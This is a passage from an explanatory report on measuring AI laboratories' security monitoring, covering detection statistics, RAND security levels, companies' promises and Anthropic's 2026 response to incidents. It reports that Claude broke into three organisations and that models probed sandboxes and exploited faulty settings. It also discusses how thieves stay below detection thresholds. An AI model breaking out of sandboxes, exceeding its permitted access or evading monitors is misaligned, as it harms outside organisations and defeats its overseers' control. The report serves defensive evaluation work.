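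The results should also include the number of false alarms during the same weeks, since a team can catch almost anything by making its detectors too sensitive for practical use, and the number of correct alerts that someone dismissed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. The warnings weren't about intruders, but a test that checked only whether the monitor raised an alert would have counted them as successes.

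A median response time can hide a very slow response. If staff take 6, 9, 11, 14 and 190 minutes to decide to act on five planted events, the median is only 11 minutes, but in 190 minutes a thief with a 10 Gbit/s connection could copy a 2 TB model seven times.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a laboratory runs 20 exercises and detects the attackers every time. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of such a record is:

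chance of no misses in 20 exercises = (1 − m)²⁰

A laboratory whose miss rate, m, is about 14%, or one attacker in seven, still has a 5% chance of a perfect test record. Statisticians call 14% the upper limit on m at 95% confidence.

| Exercises | Missed | Upper limit on the true miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

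The calculation treats the exercises as independent. Repeating one attack twenty times after staff have written a rule to catch it provides closer to one exercise's worth of evidence than twenty.

The limit also applies only to attackers like those in the exercises. Canale's system, for example, missed most attacks of types he hadn't used to tune it. If a red team imitates criminals, catching it every time is only weak evidence that a laboratory would catch spies. Suppose a laboratory misses 5% of criminals and 80% of spies, and one intruder in four is a spy. It then misses about 24% of intruders, but exercises that imitate only criminals would suggest a miss rate of about 5%.

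A laboratory is unlikely to hire a red team 299 times. Automatic probes can easily reach that number, but they test the alarms, not the judgement of the staff who read them. AI may eventually make realistic exercises cheaper. Anthropic says its automated red-teaming system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. But the system attacked filters against biological weapons misuse, a much narrower task than crossing a network unnoticed.

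Tests of slow theft can take weeks. The CUSUM detector described earlier can need more than 18 days to detect an extra 10 GB a day, so five days without an alert don't show that it is broken. Staff could send random data out of the network at several rates, for at least three weeks each, to find the slowest theft they can reliably catch.

### What RAND's security levels ask for

RAND's 2024 report on model weights defined the five cumulative security levels that its later study of algorithmic insights also used.

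| Level | Whom it should stop | Monitoring it adds | Testing it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A log of access to sensitive assets | Internal reviews |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Logs of all sensitive interactions, tracking of weight copies, qualified staff always available | Outside reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Manual checks, automatic anomaly detection, decoys, frequent searches for signs of compromise | Continuous attempts to break in, an elite outside red team that sees the design and code and also plays insiders |
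| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Alerts drawn from all monitoring logs, hardware protection for those logs | Manual and automatic attempts to steal the weights, testers with experience of intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, routine device inspections | An active search for unknown flaws |

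Monitoring increases most between levels 2 and 4. Level 5 relies mainly on isolating the weights on a network whose only outside connection is for customers to use the model. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible.

The levels describe activities rather than results. In its overview, RAND asks for "frequent" and "ongoing" checks but sets no maximum time to detection, so two laboratories could both claim level 3 even if one finds its intruders in a day and the other in a year. RAND didn't intend the benchmarks as a compliance standard. A laboratory that uses them should add its own targets for the four measurements.

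Thiergart's personal guess in May 2025 was that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and approaching level 3, while some were much lower. Several laboratories have changed their security since.

Thiergart also co-leads a task force that is turning level 5 into a detailed standard. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force wants American laboratories to be able to activate level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft in March 2026. It is meant to make this possible by 2028 or 2029, and it concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

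The draft puts the weights in enclaves inside an isolated network. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, which should prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". Thiergart and colleagues still ask for monitoring, but the safety of the weights no longer depends on it. The cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. It would give far less protection to an algorithmic insight a few lines long, although the isolated network around the enclaves would help.

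The draft also requires exfiltration tests but lets each organisation decide how often to run them, and it hasn't yet set the bandwidth limit. Its clearest deadlines are for physical break-ins. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is lying open and within 15 minutes if it is locked away. The draft doesn't yet set a comparable deadline for analysts to respond to network alerts.

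### What the laboratories have promised

Anthropic has published the most about its plans. In 2024, it described non-binding plans for central log storage, decoys including fake model weights, and outside red teams that would imitate insiders and compromised suppliers, and it still lists these plans on its policy page. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious insiders. The target date is 1 January 2027, but Anthropic calls its roadmap targets public goals rather than hard commitments.

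The same policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's level 4 once models can help skilled teams create new biological weapons or can automate AI research. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level if other companies don't, arguing that a careful company that slowed down would leave less careful ones to set the pace.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists continuous monitoring of security logs and regular outside audits among its controls. OpenAI's new escalation rules are easier to measure because they set deadlines in minutes. The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend RAND security levels that rise with a model's abilities, up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. RAND's levels set no time limits, so these recommendations don't either.

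| Company | Most specific promise about detection | What could be measured |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Central, AI-searched records of critical development work by 1 January 2027 | The date, and the share of systems covered |
| OpenAI | Notice within 30 minutes of a flag from its reasoning monitors, then a pause unless staff clear it within 30 more | Both times, for every flag |
| Google DeepMind | Security and detection in line with a stated RAND level | Whether each listed measure exists |

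In these promises, no company says what share of attacks it expects to detect. OpenAI's promise would be the most useful to an auditor, but its deadlines apply only after a monitor flags something.

### Anthropic's changes in August 2026

Anthropic had begun a large security effort in April, months before it discovered that Claude had broken into three organisations. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their earlier work. It also blocked outbound traffic from its clusters by default and expanded monitoring of individual machines. But the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

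In August, Anthropic described a new classifier (software that sorts activity into categories) for its internal tests. When a model probes the sandbox aggressively, tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This should cut the time to containment to almost nothing for actions the classifier recognises. Anthropic gives no figures for how many such actions the classifier misses or how often it stops harmless work.

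The company also searched transcripts of recent internal tests. It found no escapes from its own sandbox tooling, but it did find faulty settings that models had used without compromising outside systems. It now asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to break out under close supervision. This red-team exercise is probably the most valuable of the new rules because it can reveal a fault before thousands of runs begin.

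In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks hadn't warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a deliberately faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model exceeds its limits. Like a planted event, the exercise creates a temptation so that testers can record what follows.

Outside reviews have so far covered particular incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that OpenAI had published an independent review of its own incident by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, while Anthropic was still planning one with METR at the end of August. Such a review can explain a known failure, but it can't show what share of intrusions a laboratory would catch. US Rep. Casar complained in a letter published by his office that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems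 would ever have caught its incidents. That is a fair judgement of Anthropic's monitoring before July, but whether it still holds depends on test results that the company hasn't published.

### Whether a laboratory can detect a leading state

Many specialists doubt that any laboratory can reliably detect a leading state's operation by itself. In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with standard products and methods, and expected level 5 to require help from the national security community. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies may need advice and support from intelligence agencies at the upper end of level 4 and at level 5. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues write that states pose threats that no single company can address.

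Long intrusions such as BRICKSTORM support this view, as does the break-in at MITRE, whose staff knew intruders' methods unusually well. The rest of the evidence is mostly expert judgement, some of it based on secret cases that outsiders can't examine. Some of the experts also have a financial interest. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to laboratories, and the paper recommends more of both. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias.

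The opposing view is that layered monitoring hinders attackers enough to matter, even if it sometimes fails. Thiergart, who wants government help with level 5, also believes laboratories can make attacks "a lot more expensive". A thief who has to steal slowly to stay below a low detection threshold needs months of unbroken access, which supports this view. In one real case, the State Department discovered Storm-0558 through a single custom alert. But the victim was itself a government department, and one success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

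RAND objects to arguments based on cost because a state that has already built its tools and infrastructure can reuse them, so another attack costs it much less than an outsider would estimate. But forcing the state to spend six months on a theft may still hurt it.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all state attacks alike. RAND distinguishes standard operations, which a leading service can carry out more than 100 times a year, from the handful that the most capable states give top priority. Monitoring has a reasonable chance against standard operations, because a service with many targets may move on from one that is slow and risky to attack. It is much less likely to deter a state that has made one laboratory's model a national priority. Against that attacker, a physical cap on outbound data protects weights better than monitoring does.

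The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about defending against states. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable ones. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered very useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Anthropic's experience with bandwidth limits suggests that a laboratory can at least operate under such limits.

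Isolation slows research, and Anthropic is now measuring by how much in its prototypes. Government help doesn't guarantee security either. MITRE followed official advice on its Ivanti devices and was still breached. The most useful help might be for an intelligence agency's hackers to attack a laboratory as a test, using methods that no private red team has. The result would be better evidence than anything the government or the laboratories have now. Thiergart has urged policymakers to support such tests.

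### What outsiders can verify

A laboratory could publish the number of unannounced exercises it ran last year, the share of steps detected, and the median and worst detection times, without revealing how any alarm works. It should not publish exactly how fast data can be copied without detection, because a thief could use that figure to stay below the limit. An auditor could instead confirm that the laboratory catches thefts above a rate known only to the auditor and the laboratory.

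A company that tests its own monitoring can improve its figures by choosing easy tests. To prevent this, an auditor could use decoy credentials at random times over a year and record when the laboratory calls to report each use. The laboratory wouldn't have to reveal its alert rules, and the auditor wouldn't need access to real weights. The auditor could also ask for a list of every read of one checkpoint on a given day ten months earlier, which would quickly show whether the logs exist and whether staff can search them. A laboratory that fails these tests has little chance of detecting an intrusion by a state, though passing them doesn't show that it would.

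No common rules for such audits exist yet. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked audit protocols seventh in importance among the field's priorities, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness. The level 5 draft lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether that provides meaningful assurance. Anthropic shares its unredacted roadmap with its board and all full-time employees. It also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside laboratories. Such evaluators could run the decoy test themselves, as long as the laboratory doesn't choose the dates and can't stop them from publishing a bad result.
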